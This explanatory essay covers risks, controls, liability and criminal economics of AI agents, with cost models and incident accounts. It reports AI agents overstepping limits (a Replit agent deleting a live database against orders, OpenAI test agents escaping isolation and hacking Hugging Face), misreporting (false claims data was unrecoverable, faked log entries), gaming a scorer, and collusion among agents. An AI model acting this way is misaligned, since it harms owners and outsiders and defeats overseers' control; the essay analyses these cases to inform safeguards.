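In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had told the agent to make no more changes without his permission, but it deleted the app's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him wrongly that he couldn't get the data back, and Lemkin restored it himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would keep customers' test databases separate from their live ones.

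Lemkin's instruction was only text in the model's input, and models don't follow every instruction. Replit's fix is more reliable, because an agent with no access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads its instructions.

### Thousands of copies

Copies of a model share its flaws. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 employees has an independent 1% chance of misreading its refund rule. About ten will misread it. If 1,000 copies of one model do the work instead, and the model has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, there is a 99% chance that no copy misreads it and a 1% chance that they all do. The average is ten in both cases. But if each misreading costs $5,000, the company with employees will lose about $50,000, while the company with agents will probably lose nothing but has a 1% chance of losing $5 million.

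Real copies fall between these extremes, because they deal with different customers and a model's output varies from run to run. A company can also correct all the copies at once, while retraining 1,000 employees might take months.

Agents can also do a lot of damage before anyone responds. If an agent pays 20 wrong refunds a minute at $40 each, the company loses $800 a minute. The loss reaches $24,000 if a manager stops the agent after half an hour, and $480,000 if the manager is asleep and doesn't stop it for ten hours.

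Agents can influence each other. If each misbehaving agent draws in *R* others on average, and *R* is below 1, then one misbehaving agent leads to a total of 1/(1 − *R*), counting itself, which is two when *R* is 0.5 and ten when *R* is 0.9. If *R* is above 1, the number can keep growing until there are few agents left to draw in. A developer who tests agents one at a time won't learn what *R* is.

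### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software, with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and from each other. Some got around both restrictions, set up a shared message board and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers publish AI models and data.

OpenAI invited two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate. They spent six days at the company and were not paid, but they used about $400,000 of free computing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and about 700 joined the attack.

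The agents mostly seem to have wanted a better test score. Many had an impossible task, which the people who wrote the test hadn't realised. They had found a way to produce the answers by cheating, but believed the scoring program would also check how they had got them. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

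Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that were already active on the board, and more than 90% of them quickly joined the attack once it had begun. In their written reasoning, the agents often recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they treated helping the group as worthwhile. One agent reasoned that it shouldn't do unauthorised harm to a real company. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on. A few agents refused, and some tried to stop others from copying private data.

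A handful of agents organised much of the work. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work directly or indirectly from a single coordinating agent. But better behaviour from that agent alone might not have prevented the attack, because others later took over as coordinators.

### Nobody noticed for a week

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* puts the intrusion at about 17,600 actions over five days, or one every 25 seconds, day and night. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI didn't know about the break-in until a week after it happened. The agents' last serious attack on Hugging Face was on 13 July. Hugging Face told the public about an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected it to its own agents on 20 July, after an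 alert about something they were doing inside OpenAI's own systems.

An OpenAI team saw early warnings in late May, when agents were using a message board and reaching the internet, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how serious what the team had seen was. More monitoring would not have helped much if the people who saw the results had no clear duty to pass them on.

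OpenAI has since tested its current monitoring system on records of the incident and concluded that the system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. But the company had used lessons from the incident to improve the system, so it may do less well on a different kind of attack.

In another test, OpenAI's models were over 100 times less likely to compromise computer systems when they ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT customers get. With enough agents, even that reduction may not prevent all misbehavior. If one agent in 100 would otherwise have misbehaved, a hundredfold reduction leaves one in 10,000, and OpenAI had launched tens of thousands. A single agent's request for help was enough to start the main message board.

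The attackers obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data from Hugging Face. Hugging Face replaced the affected passwords and keys and, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), reported the attack to law enforcement. OpenAI locked away the model mainly responsible. It later paused some training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

Other incidents have since come to light. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents used keys they found online to get Census Bureau data, and that Anthropic admitted its own agents had escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers found about 17,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a disused German wiki,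 and that the company acknowledged it hadn't told the public. These cases suggest that the public hears about some incidents late or by accident. They don't show how often agents misbehave in ordinary offices, where they usually have more safeguards and easier tasks.

### Limits on what agents can do

A company's best protection is limits that hold even when the agent misbehaves. The simplest limit is to give each agent only the permissions it needs. An agent that reads supplier contracts needs to open the contract files, but not to change them or send payments.

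Some agents have to send payments or delete files to be useful. A company using such an agent can require a person's approval for actions that can't be undone. If it required approval for everything, employees would soon approve requests without reading them. Lemkin's agent might have caused no harm if Replit's software had refused to delete a live database until he approved it.

Approving single actions isn't always enough. An agent allowed to give refunds of up to $100 without approval could give 500 refunds of $90, spending $45,000 in total. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a similar weakness in agents that work for hours or days. During internal use, one agent worked for an hour to find a way around a restriction so that it could publish its work on GitHub. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI paused access to the model and added monitoring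 of the whole sequence of actions.

Limits on spending and speed work even if nobody notices the problem. With a cap of $2,000 a day, the agent that pays wrong refunds while the manager sleeps loses the company $2,000 instead of $480,000. But if 500 agents each have their own $2,000 cap, they can lose $1 million a day between them, so the company also needs a cap on the total. Caps will sometimes stop an agent that is doing what it should on an unusually busy day.

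People outside the company need to know whose agent they are dealing with. Each agent's messages and payments could carry a label identifying the agent and its principal, the person or company it works for. A supplier that received 300 cancellations in an hour would then know whom to call.

The company also needs its own record of what each agent did, stored where agents can't change it. Wijk and colleagues found entries faked by agents in about 7% of the records they examined. All the fakes they found were small tests, but better fakes would have been harder to find. The records were also so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

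AI monitoring is much cheaper than human monitoring. It adds about 20% to the cost of the computing it covers, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. For an agent that costs $2 to run on a contract, monitoring would add about 40 cents, compared with $100 for an hour of a lawyer's time.

### A halt within 35 seconds

On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's research models got limited internet access during training and sent questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person responded three minutes later. The system should also have stopped the run automatically but didn't, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

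In November OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes how it now controls its models between training and release. It trains its most capable models without internet access, and has other models continually try to break through the barriers. Staff can stop a run through a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. OpenAI's *Control Room* explains that the system covers all its research computing and also stops the models if it breaks down. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese account of the paper, the halt works even if a researcher's own program has no stop function, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

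The 35 seconds begin only once a person or an automatic rule has decided to stop the run. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The table compares the September incident with a case where the alert is just as slow and staff take the full 30 minutes.

| | September incident | November system, with a slow decision |
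|---|---|---|
| Time until the alert | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time until someone decides to stop the run | About 2 hours 33 minutes, including the halt | 30 minutes |
| Time to halt | (included above) | 35 seconds |
| Total | About 2 hours 48 minutes | About 46 minutes |
| Actions at the average pace of the Hugging Face attack | About 410 | About 110 |

In the second case, the agent would take only one or two of the 110 actions during the halt itself, so faster detection and decisions would help far more than a faster halt. OpenAI's system is meant to stop a run automatically if it detects that a model has reached the internet, which would remove the 30 minutes. But the automatic stop is the part that failed in September, so companies need to test their stop mechanisms as regularly as their alarms.

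OpenAI's halt also covers only its own research. A company that uses agents needs its own way to stop them, preferably one that doesn't leave tasks such as payroll half finished. Nobody else can halt a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers, even if that person is careless or a criminal. OpenAI expects downloadable models to soon match the abilities of the ones in the Hugging Face attack.

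### Can outsiders tell whether the controls work?

AI companies mostly assess their own controls. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (2026) that misalignment, where a model acts on goals its developers didn't intend, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. In METR's October review of the argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training.

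They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested. If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, that reassurance won't last as the models improve.

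Anthropic could have vetoed that review, but it removed nothing. It has since given METR better terms. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that in October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk assessors, and that Anthropic has no veto over what they publish about risk. But it can still remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI speeds up the company's research, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions, but readers have to take many of them on trust.

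The investigation at OpenAI was narrower. The company and the investigators agreed on seven questions, which did not include whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether its planned fixes would work. A full investigation would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, and METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

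Under the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will choose their auditors before the standards are known.

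A financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with its bank statements and with established accounting rules, but auditors of AI companies have no equivalent. Cotra (2026) warns in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that models may just have learned to do well on the tests. Auditors can still check simpler things, such as whether halting an agent takes 35 seconds and whether anyone answers an alert at 3 a.m.

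### One overseer and 5,000 decisions

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets the most detailed legal duties of human oversight. They apply to "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that rank job applicants, score people for credit or decide on school admissions. Under Article 14, developers must design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, watch for problems, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override or ignore its results, and stop it. Under Article 26, the company that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority.

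The EU postponed these duties in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. The delay gives companies and regulators more time to work out technical standards, but agents will be making many more decisions by the time the duties apply.

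Suppose a company receives 5,000 job applications and has agents rank them in a day. One overseer working for eight hours would have less than six seconds for each application. To give each one five minutes, the company would need about 52 overseers.

The Act sets no maximum number of decisions per overseer. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, and a person must be able to override any decision but need not review every one. For one especially sensitive use, identifying people from their faces or other physical features, the Act generally requires at least two people to confirm each match. Lawmakers did not require individual review for hiring, so one overseer could probably meet the duty by watching error rates, checking samples, handling appeals and stopping the system when something looked wrong. No court has interpreted the duty yet.

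This kind of oversight can catch a flaw that affects many applicants, but it does little for one applicant whom the agent rejected by mistake, unless that applicant knows to complain. EU data protection law already offers some help by generally giving people a right not to be subject to important decisions made solely by a machine. Regulators have advised that token human involvement doesn't count, and it would be hard to argue that six seconds per application is more than token.

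Most of the agent work in the earlier examples, such as reading supplier contracts or translating a program, isn't high-risk under the Act. The Act also largely exempts research and testing that companies do before they release a system, so its rules on human oversight would not have covered the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

### Who pays for the damage?

Courts don't treat an AI agent as a person who can be sued, so a claim has to be against people or companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger had relied on wrong advice about fares from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages. The ruling binds no other court, but it fits the usual principle that a business is responsible for what it tells its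 customers.

Liability is harder to divide when several companies are involved. The developer trains the model, the deployer builds it into a service or a business, and the user tells it what to do. A common approach in the economics of law is to hold liable whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

Suppose 10,000 companies deploy a model with a flaw that gives each of them a 1% chance of losing $20,000. Each company expects to lose $200, so none will spend $500 to protect itself. Together they expect to lose $2 million, and the developer could fix the flaw for $1 million. If the developer has to pay for the losses, it has a good reason to fix the flaw. But the developer doesn't know which files an agent needs at each company. A deployer can remove an agent's access to a live database in five minutes, so it makes more sense for the deployer to pay if it left that access open for no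 reason. A user who deliberately tells an agent to do something harmful should usually pay for the result.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* similarly proposes that governments require developers, the companies that host models, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. OpenAI benefits from dividing responsibility this way, but the idea is sensible because no developer can secure its customers' computers.

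Dividing responsibility among developer, host, deployer and user wouldn't have helped OpenAI much in the Hugging Face case, because it filled all four roles. California sued the company on 16 November 2026. According to the Los Angeles Times's *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026), the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

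OpenAI's report could help both sides. The company wrote that some early signs should have triggered a faster response, and that it hadn't applied its usual monitoring to these tests. But it had tested the barriers around the agents, and the agents got past them through previously unknown security flaws. A court may have to decide whether OpenAI needed to foresee this particular route, or only the general risk that agents being tested for hacking ability might break into a system.

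### Should the rules be stricter?

Under ordinary negligence rules, the victim has to show that the company was careless. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The difference can matter in cases like the earlier supplier contracts example, where the company gained $30 per contract from an agent that nobody checked, while false reports of a breach cost suppliers an average of $45.

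Liability can make agents safer without stopping useful work. Suppose now that asking the supplier before withholding a payment costs an average of $12 per contract and prevents 90% of the suppliers' losses, reducing them to $4.50 per contract. A company that doesn't have to pay for those losses has no financial reason to ask. A company that does have to pay still gains $13.50 per contract after asking and covering the remaining losses, so it keeps using the agent, and the suppliers lose nothing overall.

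A negligence rule should in theory give the same result, because a company that skips a $12 step that prevents $40.50 of losses is careless. But a supplier that has lost $900 would spend that much on nine hours of a $100-an-hour lawyer. The supplier would also have to find out what the agent did from records that the other company holds. Many small losses would go unpaid, which is a good argument for strict liability when agents cause a lot of small harm to outsiders.

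The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software and is due to apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It lets people claim for injury, damaged property or lost personal data caused by a defective product, without proving that the manufacturer was careless. Businesses can't claim, so the directive would help neither the supplier nor Hugging Face.

Strict liability could also prevent useful work. With 15% checking and $100 mistakes, the company in the contract example gained only $15.75 per contract, so it would stop reading the small contracts if liability insurance cost $16 per contract. Insurance may be expensive because copies of a model share its flaws. An insurer that covers 1,000 drivers can count on most of them having no accident this year, but if it covers 1,000 companies that use the same model, it could face 1,000 claims in a week. Large AI companies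 could pay such claims more easily than start-ups, so strict liability might also reduce competition. If developers paid for all the harm, deployers would have less reason to restrict their agents' access.

Governments can also regulate what companies do before any harm occurs. OpenAI (2026) describes how it plans to comply with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which requires large developers to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run for their most advanced models. It accepts that these documents can't yet be as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power. Requiring that rigour now would amount to a ban, but a rule would do little if it accepted any document.

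Stricter liability may also make companies hide incidents. Wijk and colleagues wrote that the risk of discouraging developers from inviting outside investigators affected some of their decisions about the report. California sued OpenAI less than three months after the company published its own account. Other companies may conclude that it is safer to investigate privately.

One answer is to make investigations compulsory. On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to OpenAI's terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has after a plane crash. American law bars people from using the NTSB's reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages, so victims can still sue but have to prove their case with other evidence. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators publish what went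 wrong without deciding who should pay.

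## Which crimes become profitable when skilled labour is cheap?

Liability rules work on companies that victims can find and sue, but they are much less effective against criminals, who try to stay hidden. Some crimes, however, have been too much work to be worth committing. Searching a stranger's files for blackmail material takes hours, and most strangers can't pay enough to justify the time.

### Many crude attacks or a few tailored ones

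Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, use a simple model of criminals who break into computers for money:

value of an attack = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of preparing the attack

Preparing an attack means finding a software flaw and a way to exploit it. A criminal can increase profits by taking more from each victim, reaching more victims or spending less on preparation.

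When people did all the work, criminals had to choose between many victims and a high profit from each. Ransomware gangs lock a victim's files and demand money to unlock them. Almost everyone wants their files back, so a gang can send the same demand to thousands of people without knowing anything about them. But people with backups can refuse, and others would pay far more to keep one embarrassing message private. Someone has to read the files to find that message, so criminals reserved this work for rich targets such as banks.

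Suppose a gang spends $50,000 on preparation and breaks into 10,000 computers. A standard demand would bring in an average of $20 per computer, because most victims don't pay. A demand based on the victim's own files would bring in $150 on average, and $5,000 from each of the 50 richest victims. Reading one victim's files would take a person five hours and cost $250 at $50 an hour, while an agent could do it for $10.

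| | Victims | Profit per victim | Total after preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard demand to everyone | 10,000 | $20 | $150,000 |
| People tailor demands to the richest 50 | 50 | $4,750 | $187,500 |
| People tailor demands to everyone | 10,000 | −$100 | −$1,050,000 |
| Agents tailor demands to everyone | 10,000 | $140 | $1,350,000 |

The gang could combine the first two approaches and earn $386,500, but it would still earn more than three times as much with agents. Tailoring a demand earns $130 more per victim than sending a standard one. It costs $250 if a person does it and $10 if an agent does, so it is a newly viable task, like reading the small supplier contracts.

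### What it costs to search half a million emails

Carlini and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and two universities, tested part of this on real data. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, about half a million emails from 150 of its employees became public. The researchers searched these for passwords with conventional software and with language models. The conventional software, which companies use to stop their own data from leaking, cost about $1.50 to run and found slightly more than 300 passwords. Just under 70% of what it flagged was correct. The cheapest suitable language models cost $60 to $100, found over 600 passwords and were right more than 95% of the time.

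The researchers estimate that a thief would profit from using the language model if a stolen password were worth more than 40 cents. People send fewer passwords by email than they did in 2001, so the comparison between the two methods is more useful than the number of passwords.

The model's advantage was larger in other languages. When the researchers translated 1,000 of the documents, the conventional software found only 21 passwords in Arabic, Bengali or Mandarin, while the model's results varied by no more than 6% across ten languages. People who write in a language that few criminals read are losing the partial protection this gave them.

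In a harder test, the researchers gave a model all of one employee's emails at once and asked it to describe everyone that employee wrote to. The model correctly worked out that one man was having an affair with a colleague. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, could do the task reliably, and running it on the whole collection would have cost several thousand dollars. At $3,000, that is $20 per employee, which is already low enough to make some victims profitable to target. The researchers expected the price to fall. They had found that one small model spotted passwords better than the original GPT-4 at a hundredth of the price.

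Some searches remained a waste of money. The researchers had a model look through a million random images from the web, at about a cent each. It found 12 that contained real financial information, so a criminal would have spent more than $800 to find each one.

### Programs too small to attack

Preparation costs have protected small programs too. Finding a flaw takes about as much work in a program with a thousand users as in one with a million. Popular programs are harder to attack, but not a thousand times harder. If a criminal can make 50 cents per user and has to pay an expert $10,000 to prepare the attack, it is profitable only if the program has more than 20,000 users. If an agent can prepare it for $400, that threshold falls to 800 users.

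Carlini and colleagues ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 200 Chrome extensions with fewer than 1,000 users each. It reported flaws in 54. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 19, three of them serious. The computing cost $270, or $90 per serious flaw, not counting the researchers' time. Claude couldn't turn the flaws into working attacks, and the researchers thought the method was still too expensive for criminals in 2025. They argued that easy flaws remained because nobody had had a reason to look for them in programs this small.

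### Fraud written for one person

Most fraudsters send one message to millions of people, while a few research a single target and write something that person is likely to believe. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on 101 volunteers in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*. Generic fraudulent emails got 12% of recipients to click a link. Emails that human experts tailored to each person got 54%, as did emails that an AI researched and wrote by itself.

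If those rates hold more widely, a fraudster can now get an expert's results without paying for the expert's hours. But each group had only about 25 people, so the true rate for the AI's emails could easily be 40% or 70%. Clicking a link also doesn't mean handing over money, and the study didn't measure losses. The same researchers found that a language model could recognise well over 90% of the fraudulent emails with few false alarms, so cheap labour also helps email providers.

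### Why criminals can live with errors

An agent's full cost includes checking its work and the damage from mistakes that get through. Criminals spend little on checking and bear little of the damage. Carlini and colleagues point out that if 10% of attacks fail because a model reported a nonexistent flaw, the criminal loses only about 10% of the value. In the ransom example, the gang's profit would fall from $140 to $125 per victim.

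An honest business may be unable to accept even half that error rate. In the contract example, a 5% error rate made the agent not worth running when each missed mistake cost $1,000. Criminals can therefore use a new model months before most businesses trust it with similar work.

People who defend computer systems have a similar problem. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports an argument by Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). An attacker's agent gets a clear signal when it succeeds, because it is either inside the system or it isn't. A defender's agent has no equivalent signal, since a quiet week may mean that the defences worked or that nobody attacked. It also works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the shutdown it was meant to prevent. Someone has to weigh each change and answer for it, which adds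 human time back into the cost.

A failed attack can still expose the criminals behind it. If each failure has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing the whole operation, a gang that fails 1,000 times has a 63% chance of exposure. Exposure matters much less to a gang that can start again under another name than to one whose members live where the police will arrest them.

### A break-in for $168

The 2025 paper assumed that models were worse than human experts at finding and using flaws, and would mostly help criminals with simple attacks on many people. Models have improved a great deal since. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), the network had stronger security than AISI's earlier simulations, and AISI did not deliberately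 plant a way in. The table gives the results for three OpenAI models, with times and costs from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

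The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. At $100 an hour, $168 would pay for less than two hours of a security specialist's time. In April, the best model had only just managed AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three ways in which the test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the model refuse such work, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. A security team might greatly reduce the success rate but change the economics less. If defenders stopped nine attempts in ten, each success would still cost only about $1,700 in computing.

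Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports clearer limits in tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the challenges rated hard, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category.

Safeguards make the public version harder for criminals to use. In OpenAI's own tests with requests designed to get around its hacking rules, Astra refused 91.5%, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would still have a 59% chance of getting past Astra's safeguards at least once. In practice, attempts resemble each other and OpenAI watches for suspicious accounts, so the real chance may be much lower. But criminals can avoid OpenAI's safeguards altogether by using downloadable models.

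### The attacks of autumn 2026

For much of the year, officials expected a rise in attacks but had not yet seen one. In September, Martin reported that software makers had been fixing flaws at record rates since June without a comparable rise in attacks. On 24 November, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers combined freely available hacking software with either cheap downloadable models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

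The NCSC's description fits the economic model well. The tools made attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough, but they exploited no new weaknesses and gave attackers no ability that a typical attacker lacked. An agent can find in minutes a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years, because no human attacker would have bothered to look everywhere. The agents were easy to detect, and the NCSC said that standard security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. It gave no count of attacks.

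In November the FBI issued a notice, reprinted in JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), about one such tool. The tool lets people with very little technical skill attack many organisations at once. The FBI links it to attacks on South Korean financial institutions in which criminals took personal information on about 67,000 people. Its developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate. On 5 December the FBI warned of AI-assisted campaigns since at least October against government, law enforcement and other critical organisations around the world. It didn't name the agencies or the attackers, as Skinner notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), and it didn't publish any totals.

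Japan has the best numbers. Companies there must report leaks of personal data within days, and the Personal Information Protection Commission's *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (recent trends in leaks through unauthorised access) counts the reports by month:

| 2026 | Reports | Reports per day |
|---|---|---|
| April | 166 | 5.5 |
| June | 185 | 6.2 |
| August | 235 | 7.6 |
| September | 303 | 10.1 |
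| 1–16 October | 830 | 51.9 |

The daily rate of reports rose fivefold between September and early October. The number of attacks probably rose by less, because when criminals break into a firm that handles data for other companies, the firm and its clients may each report the leak. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a single attack in November that affected about 2,200 companies. It also cites a private survey in which breaches at business cloud services rose from fewer than 10 a month before the autumn to 52 in November.

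The commission's figures don't mention AI. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) says that many of the breaches are thought to involve it, but doesn't give a share. The timing of the rise matches the British and American warnings, so AI is a likely cause of much of it. Some of these criminals would have attacked by hand anyway, but nobody can survey them to find out what share.

Small breaches did not become a larger share of the total, although they should have if agents had mainly made small targets worth attacking. Where the commission knew the size, breaches affecting up to 100,000 people were 94% of reports in April and 93% in early October. But that category is too broad to show whether agents had this effect, since a shift from companies with 50,000 customers to companies with 500 would not change its share.

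### Work that defenders used to skip

Defenders have also left work undone. Much of the world's software is old, and paying experts to search all of it for flaws would have cost more than most owners thought it was worth. Agents make that search affordable for owners as well as criminals. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) previewed a November speech in which Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said that developers of Linux, which runs much of the internet, had fixed more than 1,000 flaws in its core in a month.

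Defenders gain most if they search first. Suppose a program has 20 flaws and a model can find 18. If the owner runs the model and repairs those 18, a criminal who later uses the same model will mostly look for flaws that have already been fixed. Models tend to make the same mistakes, which weakens AI checkers but helps the owner here, because the criminal's model will likely miss the same two flaws. A criminal with a very different or much better model could still find them.

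Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in April 2026 through Project Glasswing. It held back its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and gave it only to selected organisations to secure their software. In June, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and concluded that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that its practical advantage in finding them was unclear.

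Attackers have to exploit a flaw to profit from it, but a model's ability to exploit flaws also helps owners, who need to know which reports are real. In the Chrome test, 35 of the model's 54 reports were wrong, and people had to check all of them. A model that can demonstrate a flaw on a test copy of the program does that checking itself, so the owner's programmers can start on the repair.

### Finding a flaw is not repairing it

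A software flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and users install it. Suppose a criminal has a 1% chance of finding a particular flaw each day, and cheap agents raise this to 5%. The table shows the chance that a criminal finds the flaw before the fix is installed.

| Time until repair | 1% chance per day | 5% chance per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 7% | 30% |
| 30 days | 26% | 79% |
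| 90 days | 60% | 99% |

If criminals search five times as effectively, an owner who used to take a week to repair a flaw must do it in less than a day and a half to keep the risk at 7%. Finding the flaw early helps only if the owner then repairs it quickly. A published repair can increase the danger for people who are slow to install it, because criminals can study it to learn what the flaw was.

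Large software companies can probably speed up, since agents can write repairs as well as find flaws. Their customers may be slower. A hospital has to test an update before installing it on equipment that patients depend on, and hundreds of repairs now arrive in a single update. The NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to prepare for repairs to problems that have built up over decades. Chismon recommends starting agents on low-risk jobs, such as summarising reports of new threats, and judging each further use partly by whether the organisation could undo a mistake. An agent that only lists forgotten accounts and out-of-date programs would be a reasonable early step, because it changes nothing and those are the weaknesses that attackers used this autumn.

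Small programs are in a worse position. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the developers of the Chrome extensions in which they had confirmed flaws. One replied and fixed the extension, and the rest never answered. Agents can make it cheap to search an abandoned program for flaws, but no one is left to release a fix, so its users are safe only if they hear about the flaw and remove the program.

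## What happens to privacy when anyone can be investigated cheaply?

There are reasons to investigate a stranger other than blackmail and fraud. An employer might want to know who wrote an angry post about the company, and a police force might want to know where every driver in a city went last month. Most people have been safe from this kind of attention because gathering and combining the available information about them would have taken someone days of work. Lawyers call this protection practical obscurity.

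### A criminal record in scattered files

The phrase "practical obscurity" entered American law through the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). A CBS reporter and a press group had asked the FBI for the criminal record of Charles Medico, whose family's company had allegedly won defence contracts with the help of a corrupt congressman. Arrests and convictions are public events, so in principle anyone could have found his by visiting enough courthouses. The FBI kept such records on more than 24 million people, with one file per person, and refused to release Medico's.

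The Court sided with the FBI. It saw a "vast difference" between a computerised summary in one place and records someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations around the country. The judges reasoned that if the facts had been freely available, the government wouldn't have spent money compiling them and the reporters wouldn't have needed to ask.

The ruling covers only what the government must hand over under the Freedom of Information Act. Anyone may still visit the courthouses and compile the same file. In 1989 the cost of doing so protected most people well enough, but an agent that can search online records for a few dollars removes much of that protection.

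### The price of following a car

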